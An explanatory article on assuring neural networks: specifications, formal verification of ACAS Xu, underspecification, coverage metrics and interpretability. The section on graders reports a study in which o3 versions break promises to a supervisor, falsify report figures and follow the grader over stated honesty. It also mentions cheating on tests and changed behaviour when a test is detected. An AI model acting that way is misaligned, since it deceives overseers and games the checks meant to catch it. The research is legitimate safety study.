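Training doesn't verify anything either, because the optimizer produces agreement with the examples, so that agreement isn't independent evidence. A stated error rate on held-out images is more useful. It is a kind of specification, but it covers only average performance. A detector could meet it and still miss every wheelchair user, if wheelchair users are rare enough in the images.

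### What the missing specification costs

Salay and Czarnecki tried to put a number on the damage. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which deals with software, lists 83 methods, from coding guidelines to system tests, and gives a strength of recommendation for each at every automotive level from A to D. Taking verification methods and testing methods separately, they asked which ones engineers could still use if either the specification or an interpretable implementation were missing. They then computed

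*S*(*a*) = Σₘ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σₘ *R*(*m*, *a*)

where *a* is the automotive level, *C*(*m*) is 1 if method *m* still applies and 0 if it doesn't, and *R*(*m*, *a*) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. If a level called for two highly recommended methods and one recommended one, and only the last still applied, the score would be 1/5. They averaged the scores over the four levels, which hardly differed.

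| What engineers have | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| An implementation they can interpret, but no specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an implementation they can't interpret | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, only about half of testing methods and half of verification methods can be used. Testing is affected because testers are supposed to derive many of their cases from requirements. If there is a specification but the implementation is opaque, almost all testing methods still work, but three quarters of verification methods don't, because inspections and walkthroughs need something a person can read.

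Neither row describes the pedestrian detector, which lacks both a complete specification and a readable implementation. Lacking both can't leave more methods usable than lacking one, so the detector's scores are at most 0.26 and 0.52. The analysis dates from August 2018, and its scores reflect two researchers' judgement of whether a method applies, not how many faults it would find. The analysis also treats a specification as something engineers either have or lack, although partial specifications are possible and newer standards use them.

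### A network that has one

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, fits the second row of the table fairly well. Its developers first built it around a large lookup table, which they computed by optimising the trade-off between midair collisions and unnecessary alerts. The lookup table gives one of five advisories for each encounter, based mainly on the distance, angle, heading and speeds of the two aircraft: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern in certified avionics, so the developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units.

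The developers could specify the function as a table without learning, and they trained networks to save memory. Because the table came first, anyone can compare a network's advice with it. The comparison is less exact between the table's entries, where the networks, which are continuous, can sometimes do better than the table.

An earlier method of certification ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Engineers can't show that a continuous function never fails between the simulated encounters, however many they run. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore set out to prove properties of the networks for whole regions of input. They turned each property into a search for a counterexample. If an exhaustive search finds no input in the region that violates the property, the property holds for the whole region.

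The hidden units cause the difficulty. Each one replaces negative sums with zero, so it has two modes, and the arithmetic within each mode is linear and easy to solve. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, delays choosing modes as long as possible. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits into two cases only when the repairs keep failing. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the others were often tight enough to determine all their modes.

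Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved for 42 networks that, in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict". For a property about distant, slower intruders, they got proofs for 41 networks after more than four days of computing and ran out of time on the other four. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow, was false in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. The team later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the property. Another search found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. This was a real error, which the developers meant to fix by retraining.

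So a learned component can have a specification, and engineers can find violations of it. But the proofs have limits. Ten properties cover much less than the whole table, and the solver used rounded arithmetic, which doesn't strictly guarantee a sound result. The proofs also cover only whether the networks give the advice they should. Katz and colleagues left for later work the proof that aircraft following that advice will avoid each other.

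### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Proofs that once took days now take minutes or less. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports results for thirteen tools run on comparable hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One benchmark consists of the ten ACAS Xu properties, which make 186 problems across the 45 networks. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN won the main track, solving 3,164 of its 3,373 problems.

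Most leading tools calculate bounds on the output layer by layer, starting from the range of allowed inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how these bounds can become too wide. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each result lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them and the tool treats them as independent, it gets a range from −4 to 4. But the sum is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The wider range still contains every possible output, but it may be too loose to prove the property. Better methods keep track of how the values depend on one another. When even those fail, a complete verifier splits the problem into subproblems, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the network in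 the worst case.

Memory is the other obstacle. In standard implementations the weights and the bounding calculations have to fit on a single processor, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units takes about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Size isn't an absolute barrier, though. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. It had more trouble with transformers, the family of architectures that language models use. The two in the competition had two or three layers and classified only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. Of 200 problems about them, α,β-CROWN solved 123. (The benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases, so an ordinary sample would have gone better.)

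One benchmark for such proofs uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO that takes 52 by 52 pixel images. The property to be proved is that at least one box still reports the same object after any change to the image within a small limit. The best tool proved this for 66 of 72 cases. But the property only extends the answer taken as right for one image to very similar images. It could be proved just as well if a labeller had called a lamppost a pedestrian and the network agreed. For the pedestrian detector, an image of a man pushing a wheelbarrow through sleet is not close to any image in the set, so no number of such proofs would cover it.

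Even near the known images, the proofs do not cover every case. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier of small photographs trained so that its answers could be proved right. It was right on 83.5 percent of the test images, but α,β-CROWN could prove it right on only 66 percent under every change of at most two brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. A similar network trained to withstand changes of eight steps was right on 57 percent and provably so on 35 percent.

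Verifiers have also been used on networks that classify text. Casadio and colleagues contributed a benchmark in which a small network classifies sentences, including questions to medical chatbots. They rewrote each sentence in many ways that keep its meaning, used a separate language model to convert the versions into lists of numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. The property to verify is that the network gives the same class to every point in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 cases, and the property was false in 662. The result covers the small classifier, which might filter requests for the clinic's language model, but not the clinic's language model itself.

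The tools also need checking. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The competition had little way to detect a false proof there because the designers had filtered out most cases with counterexamples. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

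### One process, different networks

Where a specification is missing, an assessor can fall back on the principle behind ISO 26262, that a product may be trustworthy if its developers followed a sufficiently rigorous process. This works only if the process determines every property of the product that matters for safety.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by training BERT, an early language model that is tiny by present standards, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the random order of the examples, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the usual test. But their accuracy ranged from 0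 to 66.2 percent on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, where, for example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

Some of the networks had learned to use word order, while others relied on something close to checking whether the two sentences contain the same words. Both strategies work on the training data, where the two sentences rarely differ in word order alone. Juneja and colleagues later found that the two groups occupy separate basins of the loss, so moving the weights from one group to the other means passing through networks with higher loss.

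D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the phenomenon in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and looked for it in working systems. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. They changed something arbitrary, such as the random seed, confirmed that the ordinary test score stayed the same, and then ran stress tests. For the pedestrian detector, a stress test might compare accuracy across skin tones, try a different camera, or alter one thing in an image that shouldn't affect the answer. They found underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging and predictions from patient records.

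D'Amour and colleagues found that such failures vary between networks trained on the same data, which means that chance determined what the data left open. The familiar explanation is that the training data differs from the world, for instance because photographs of cancerous skin tend to include a doctor's ink marks. That doesn't account for the variation, because every network trained on the data should then have the same defect.

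A larger experiment helps show how widely these results, now several years old, apply. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a task of recognising paraphrases. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. Most of that came from chance variation due to the finite test set, and the estimated standard deviation in true error was only 0.21 points. Picking the runs that did best on one set of examples gave almost no advantage on another. For the larger model, the standard deviation in true error was 2.08 points, so stability on a task isn't guaranteed either.

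A stable process can therefore keep the average error on familiar data within a fairly narrow range. McCoy's result shows that networks within that range can still behave in almost any way on a particular kind of unfamiliar input. Pressure transmitters of the same make also differ slightly, but in quantities for which the manufacturer has stated a tolerance. Nobody had stated a tolerance for performance on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, because nobody had thought to require one.

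This gives assessors a reason to follow the FAA and repeat assurance for every retrained version, even when only the seed has changed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't guarantee. That is sensible, but someone has to list those behaviours first, which means writing the missing specification piece by piece.

### What training rewards and what developers mean

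In reinforcement learning, the nearest thing to an enforced specification is the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Developers write it to represent what they want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what the developers intend is indistinguishable from one that does whatever the grader rewards. Similarly, a pressure trip that worked only when an inspector was present would pass every quarterly test.

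*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model's behaviour changes when it has different information about what the grader rewards. The researchers, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They trained the information into each version instead of putting it in the prompt, because capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test and respond to that. For this training they generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one thing and somebody else prefers the opposite. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so imitation can't explain the results.

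Each measurement needs two copies of the model. In one, the documents have the grader preferring feature *f* of the output and the other party, *D*, preferring its opposite. In the second copy the preferences are swapped. If *R* is the share of outputs with the feature, the measure is

Δ = logit *R*(grader prefers *f*, *D* opposes it) − logit *R*(grader opposes *f*, *D* prefers it)

where logit *R* = ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)). A positive value means that behaviour follows the grader. The opposition matters. In early trials that gave only one party's preference, the models inferred that the others must want the same, and the researchers couldn't tell whom the behaviour was meant to please.

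The researchers first tested harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late versions favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictitious European law more strongly than the early versions did. Preferences between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

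The main experiment tested honesty with a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded task completion at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The early version of the model broke its promise 40 percent of the time with the first set and 24 percent with the second. The late version broke it 87 percent of the time with the first set and 9 percent with the second. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. A second task, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

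The method has some independent support. Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right target for two of them throughout, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method also found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model, leaned much more towards the grader after other researchers had trained it in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

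The evidence about how the tendency grows comes from one run of one model family, on fairly short tasks, and the added training may have changed more than the information it was meant to change. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. Even so, the experiment establishes that ordinary tests can't reliably show whether a model's behaviour follows the specification its developers have in mind or the one its grader enforces.

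### Behaviour documents

Developers of language models publish long documents describing how they intend their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents resemble specifications in that they do not depend on how the network works inside and they apply to nearly anything a user might type.

These documents fall short because they don't determine what the model must do for each input. A few flat prohibitions come close to the form of the valve requirement. Much of the rest requires qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and good judgement when these conflict, so competent readers can disagree about whether a given reply complies. If someone asks the clinic's assistant about an unusually large dose of a medicine, one reader may think the right reply gives the number, and another that it asks a question first. An engineer can check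 the valve with a pressure gauge and a stopwatch, but an assessor checking the reply has to rely on the opinion of a person or another model. In the V model, such a document belongs near the top of the left side, alongside "identify pedestrians", with nothing below it to turn it into checkable requirements.

A document can also fail to govern behaviour when its meaning is clear. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 usually broke its promise even though the implanted documents stated plainly that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite other measurements from 2026 that support this point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its highest cheating rate yet for a public model when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Anthropic found that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of tracking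 how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

None of these figures comes from comparing a finished model's replies with the text of its developer's document, so they aren't compliance rates. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that the Model Spec might have a stronger influence than any of the parties they tested. There is some evidence that written rules have a lasting effect on models. When the researchers tried to train gpt-oss-120b to put users first, the model often reverted in early attempts to OpenAI's ranking, which places company policy above users' requests.

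Compliance would be difficult to measure properly, because a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences openly in a prompt. In one published example, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code to match the stated user preference. A high score on an open test of compliance might therefore measure how well the model detects such tests.

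The documents are still useful for assurance. They commit the developer to a view of what counts as a bad reply, which outsiders can read there but not in a reward score. An assessor can also derive stress tests from the documents, though these tests won't cover every case.

### Whether a network can be correct

Some philosophers of computer science think correctness is the wrong standard for deep learning. In conventional programming, they argue, someone writes code to meet a specification. What a deep learning model does depends far more on how people curate its data than on its algorithms, and those algorithms don't follow a requested specification. The model therefore doesn't implement anything, on any definition that ties implementation to what somebody intended. They conclude that people can't judge the model correct or incorrect and can only validate it by experiment, as scientists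 do with a hypothesis.

The verification competition provides a good test of this because some of its networks were never trained. Edoardo Manino built 100 networks directly from logical formulas, choosing the weights so that a formula has a solution exactly when some allowed input makes the network output at least 1. He knew in advance which half of the formulas had solutions. These networks implement their formulas as strictly as any program does. Whatever stops a trained network from being an implementation must therefore come from the training, not from the weights and layers.

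The claim that a trained network has no specification doesn't fit ACAS Xu's trained networks well. Their developers intended them to reproduce an existing table, and when one network disagreed with the table, the developers treated the disagreement as an error to correct. Nobody refined the table into weights step by step, so people discover only afterwards whether a network agrees with it. That matters for traceability, but correctness in the usual sense concerns only inputs and outputs. NASA's evolved antenna met its gain requirements in the same sense, although nobody had designed its bends.

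The philosophers are mostly right about the pedestrian detector. It has no complete specification, so the case that it works as a whole has to rest on experiment. Engineers can still judge it correct or incorrect on the properties they can write down, such as the height limit or giving the same answer when each pixel changes slightly.

The claim that a trained network has no specification is strongest for the language model, because its developers can't say what the one right output would be for most inputs. Engineers can still specify and check individual outputs, though this doesn't give the model itself a specification. For example, a proof checker can establish that a proof is valid regardless of what wrote it, and a small conventional program can compare a dose in the model's reply with a published maximum.

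## Whether behaviour can be traced to parts of the network

Aviation authorities ask for more than checks on a program's outputs. Assessors also want to know why each piece of code is there, because a program can pass every test and still contain a function that nobody asked for. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), from a joint project by aircraft manufacturers, NASA and the FAA, describes an assurance process that requires explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the source code. A neural network has source code too, but tracing a requirement such as "find pedestrians" down to it leads to a loop that multiplies numbers.

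### What code coverage is for

DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, requires two kinds of coverage analysis. Testers first write tests from the requirements and confirm that every requirement has at least one. Then they measure how much of the code those tests executed. If some code never ran, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something that no requirement mentions. The reasoning behind both analyses goes back to the standard's predecessor, DO-178B, and *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it in detail.

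Suppose a programmer has left a maintenance shortcut in the pressure trip's logic solver that makes the program ignore high pressure while a certain flag is on. The requirements don't mention the flag, no test turns it on, and the trip passes its tests. Coverage analysis then shows a branch that never ran, and someone has to explain it. Under the standard, tests must come from the requirements, because testers who work from the code tend to take whatever it does as the expected result and might well confirm that the shortcut works.

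The simplest measure, statement coverage, asks only that every statement run at least once. For the most critical aircraft software, the standard requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false test, such as "the pressure is high", and a decision is the whole expression that determines which way the program goes. MC/DC requires that:

- the tests use every point of entry and exit in the program;
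- every decision takes each possible outcome;
- every condition takes each possible outcome;
- each condition affects the outcome of its decision independently of the others.

The last requirement is the most demanding. Suppose the logic solver should close the valve if the pressure reads high *or* a self-check has found a fault. A tester could run one test with both conditions true and another with both false. Each condition and the decision would then have taken both values, but the code would pass even if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", or had forgotten the self-check. MC/DC needs three tests here: high pressure alone, a fault alone, and neither. The first and third differ only in the pressure, and the second and third only in the fault, so a different outcome within either pair shows that the condition that changed affects the decision.

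MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* inputs, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that software from real aircraft has contained expressions with more than 36 conditions. For 36 inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying all 69 billion combinations at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years.

MC/DC is informative because a programmer wrote each condition to draw some distinction, and a reviewer can read the code and ask whether that was the right one. But even complete MC/DC doesn't prove that a program is correct.

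### Full coverage whatever the weights are

A very small network shows how this breaks down. It takes the readings *x*₁ and *x*₂ of two pressure transmitters and reports how far apart they are:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The two hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero. A program that runs this network loops over the units, multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. The architecture fixes how many times the loops run. The only decision that depends on the data is whether a sum is positive. Because that decision has a single condition, MC/DC requires only that tests produce both outcomes.

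One test, with readings of 3 and 1, is enough to take the program through both branches, because the first unit's sum is 2 and the second's is −2. The output of 2 is correct.

If every weight is replaced, so that *h*₁ = max(0, 5*x*₁ − 2*x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, −4*x*₁ + 2*x*₂) and *y* = 0.5*h*₁ + 7*h*₂, the sums on the same test are 13 and −10. Coverage is still complete, because the weights are data and the program hasn't changed. The output is now 6.5, so the tester would notice that something was wrong. The tester would miss a smaller change in which only the last line of the original network becomes *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. The test still gives 2, but the network reports −2 when the second transmitter is the one reading high.

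In a large network, almost any input makes some sums positive and others negative. *DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in each network tested, for tasks that included classifying images, steering a car and spotting malicious files. Many programs for running networks don't contain a branch for the sign of a sum, because the processor can calculate the larger of the sum and zero directly.

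Code coverage is still useful for the system's hand-written code. For instance, it can show that no test has run the routine for handling a corrupt image. However, engineers can't use it to learn anything about how the network finds pedestrians.

### Counting neurons instead of branches

An obvious repair is to treat the weights as if they were code. A compiler could write the network out without loops, with a separate if-statement for each unit, and a coverage tool could then record which units had ever been active. That is roughly the idea of neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues proposed as a substitute for code coverage. For a set of tests *T*, a network with *N* units and a chosen threshold *t*, it is

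NC(*T*) = (number of units whose output exceeds *t* on at least one test in *T*) / *N*

With a threshold of zero, the test with readings 3 and 1 covers one of the two hidden units in the transmitter network, or 50 percent. Adding a test with readings 1 and 3 brings coverage to 100 percent and exposes the wrong sign in *h*₁ − *h*₂, so the measure detects an error that code coverage misses.

Testing every unit and branch doesn't catch enough errors. Suppose the hidden units compute max(0, 0.8*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂) and max(0, 0.8*x*₂ − 0.4*x*₁), and the output is again their sum. This network gives the right answer on both tests, which together activate every unit at least once and take every branch. But if both transmitters read 5, it reports that they disagree by 4.

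Researchers also found it hard to say what a good score was. In Pei and colleagues' comparison, the ten inputs that executed all the code activated at most 34 percent of the units, and less than 2 percent in the largest image classifiers. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost all the units, and adds that unusual behaviour still appeared after coverage reached 100 percent. Neither result helps a tester decide when to stop. The two came from different experiments, and the score depends heavily on the network and the threshold.

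Some stricter measures divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts the idea behind MC/DC to pairs of units in neighbouring layers and proves that one of the resulting criteria is stronger than neuron coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a tool that calculates six such measures, including the MC/DC version, and shows which units the tests have covered.

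A stricter coverage measure is useful only if test sets that score higher also find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test sets with the number of faults each one revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of how many faults a test set would find. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why earlier results were more encouraging. Testers trying to raise coverage often searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. These examples exist almost everywhere in the space that the coverage criteria divide up, so testers probably found them because they were searching for errors, and coverage rose at the same time.

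A later measure called NLC uses no thresholds. It measures how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. It had strong experimental results, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that it lacks properties any coverage measure needs. In their example, two tests of a single unit produce outputs of 10 and −10, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing yields a lower coverage score. NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last. On real networks, Kim and colleagues found that reordering the tests could lower the score by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so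 the score can't show what fraction of the testing is finished.

In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of coverage criteria on five transformer language models from families that include BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that merely contained noise, since any unfamiliar input will activate some new units. The erroneous inputs added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the noisy ones. The criteria were better at measuring whether a test set was varied, and gave sensible results for the spread of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations. Using them to generate tests produced 3 to 5 percent more adversarial inputs. Ren and colleagues conclude that the criteria are useful for checking simple diversity but "largely a placebo" for finding errors.

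So neuron coverage is mainly useful for noticing that a test set lacks variety. Goodloe says the basic reason it fails is that branching in a network is so simple that covering it means little. A network's behaviour also depends on which units are active together, and even the small ACAS Xu networks have far too many combinations to test. When testers find a unit that has never been active, they have no requirement to compare it with and nobody to ask what it is for. By contrast, the unexecuted branch in the trip's software was suspicious because every other branch had a known purpose.

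### Whether internal parts have functions

Engineers need to know what a part is supposed to do before they can call it defective or list the ways it might fail, as they do in failure mode and effects analysis. The detector as a whole has a function on any of the usual theories, but it is much less clear whether a group of units inside it does. Philosophers have given at least three answers to that question.

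Hurshman's 2024 article *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* gives the most sceptical answer. In most artifacts, a part gets its function from a designer's intention, so the designer must have some idea of what the part does. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, Hurshman argues that engineers have no beliefs about what the components of an opaque network do, so intentions give these components no functions. If intentions were the only source of functions, no component of the detector's network could be defective, however badly the detector performed. An engineer could still call the memory chip defective if it corrupted a stored weight, since the chip's designers intended it to store values correctly. But an engineer who blamed a group of units for a missed pedestrian would only be identifying a cause, because there would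 be no standard the units had failed to meet.

Other philosophers take the standard for correct functioning from training. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) discusses AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, further training tends to preserve the weights that turn the pattern into the answer "panda". Philosophers who think functions come from a history of selection can then say that the pattern's function is to indicate pandas, much as they assign a function to activity in a frog's brain that helped its ancestors catch flies. If the pattern failed to appear when the network was shown a panda, it would be malfunctioning, even if no engineer had ever noticed the pattern.

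This lets an engineer call part of a network defective, but the verdict can be ambiguous. Suppose that most pedestrians in the detector's training images were on zebra crossings, and that training preserved a group of units that respond to stripes. In service, the units respond to the striped shadow of a fence, and the car brakes when no one is there. The units failed if training selected them for indicating pedestrians, but they worked correctly if it selected them for indicating stripes. Their history fits both descriptions because pedestrians and stripes usually appeared together in the training images.

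The conference abstract proposes a third source of function. A system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's function, even if nobody knows about the contribution. The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The abstract argues that forming the plates was therefore the minerals' function, so minerals that failed to form them would be malfunctioning.

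This view has a clear advantage for safety work, because an engineer investigating the detector wants to know what its parts contribute to finding pedestrians on today's roads. The training history matters only as a clue. The abstract makes the same point about researchers who study the insides of networks, whose aims include predicting failures and correcting bad behaviour. Suppose the maker sells the detector for use on roads without zebra crossings. The stripe units would contribute nothing to finding pedestrians there, so on this view they would have no function to fail at. An engineer would have to classify them as something like the maintenance shortcut, a part of the system that does something nobody needs and might do harm.

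The view also has a drawback, which is greatest for a language model. If the functions of parts follow from the use of the whole, then the same units have one function in a clinic and another in a law firm, and a part could be defective for one customer and sound for another. That may be correct, but it means the developer can't give every assessor the same permanent list of the parts' functions.

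Deployment functions settle whether there is a fact about what a part should do, but an engineer who wants to use that fact still has to find it. In the Roman example, an inspector could not have checked the concrete for malfunctioning minerals and had to drop blocks in the sea and wait.

### Finding out what a part does

Engineers had this problem with other systems produced by automated search long before language models. Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a 10-by-10-cell area of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz electrical signal from a 10 kilohertz one. Thompson tested each candidate on the chip itself, without a simulator, and gave the circuit no clock to measure time with. The circuit worked after several thousand generations.

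Thompson fixed the cells at constant values one after another to see which ones affected performance. Most of the 100 cells were unnecessary, but some that mattered had no path to the output through the chip's ordinary wiring. The circuit evidently depended on physical effects that chip designers normally try to exclude, and it performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. NASA's evolved antenna also looked odd, but engineers could explain its behaviour with electromagnetic theory, whereas nobody could draw a block diagram of Thompson's circuit showing the function of each block.

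The units of a neural network affect one another only through the weights, which helps with tracing because anyone with access to the weights can list every path from input to output. Tracing is still difficult because there are so many paths and any one of them usually contributes very little.

Researchers who study networks from the inside use damage much as Thompson did, switching off a group of units to see what the network can no longer do. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that a single result of this kind can mislead. If switching off group A stops the detector from finding cyclists, A may be specialised for cyclists, or it may do something that all detection needs, and cyclists fail because they are the hardest case. Neuroscientists who study brain injuries therefore look for a double dissociation. In the detector, this would mean that switching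 off A impairs detection of cyclists but not pedestrians, while switching off a second group, B, does the reverse.

A more refined method is to transplant activity. A researcher runs the detector on a picture of an empty road, replaces the activity of a few units with their activity on a picture of a pedestrian, and checks whether a box appears. According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, however, such interventions can put the network into states that never occur in normal operation, where it may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the part under study. Looking at the inputs that activate a part most strongly isn't reliable by itself either, since a plausible pattern in those inputs may have little to do with what the part does the rest of the time.

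Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps. Researchers divide the network into parts, work out what each part does (ideally both what activates it and what its activity leads to), and test whether those descriptions are right. The first step is a research problem in its own right for networks, but not for the pressure trip, which was assembled from separate parts.

### Features that share units

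*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) notes that single units, the natural choice of part, are often a poor basis for human interpretation. One unit may respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them.

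Two units can hold three features. Think of the two units' activity as a point on a plane, and give the features three directions 120 degrees apart:

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−½, √3/2), *c* = (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only *a* is present, the reading for *a* is 1, while the readings for *b* and *c* are −½, which become 0. All three features can be read perfectly if they occur one at a time. If *a* and *b* occur together, the reading for each drops to ½. A network can tolerate this interference when most features are rare, as they are in language, where few sentences mention both sour gas and zebra crossings.

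In this example the first unit takes part in all three features, so it has no single function. The meaningful parts are directions, and a large network has room for far more nearly independent directions than it has units. Researchers look for these directions by training a second network to express the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. This method produced the 30 million concepts in Amodei's essay.

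A list of features is like a parts list. Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic's researchers published in March 2025, aims to produce something closer to a wiring diagram. Researchers build a replacement for the language model out of readable features, then trace which features influence which others on the way to a particular word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

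That explains a behaviour in terms of the network's parts, and the intervention confirms it. But the researchers got a satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their best replacement model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. Each diagram describes one prompt, and people needed hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. These figures are from early 2025, for a small commercial model of the time, and both models and tools have changed since.

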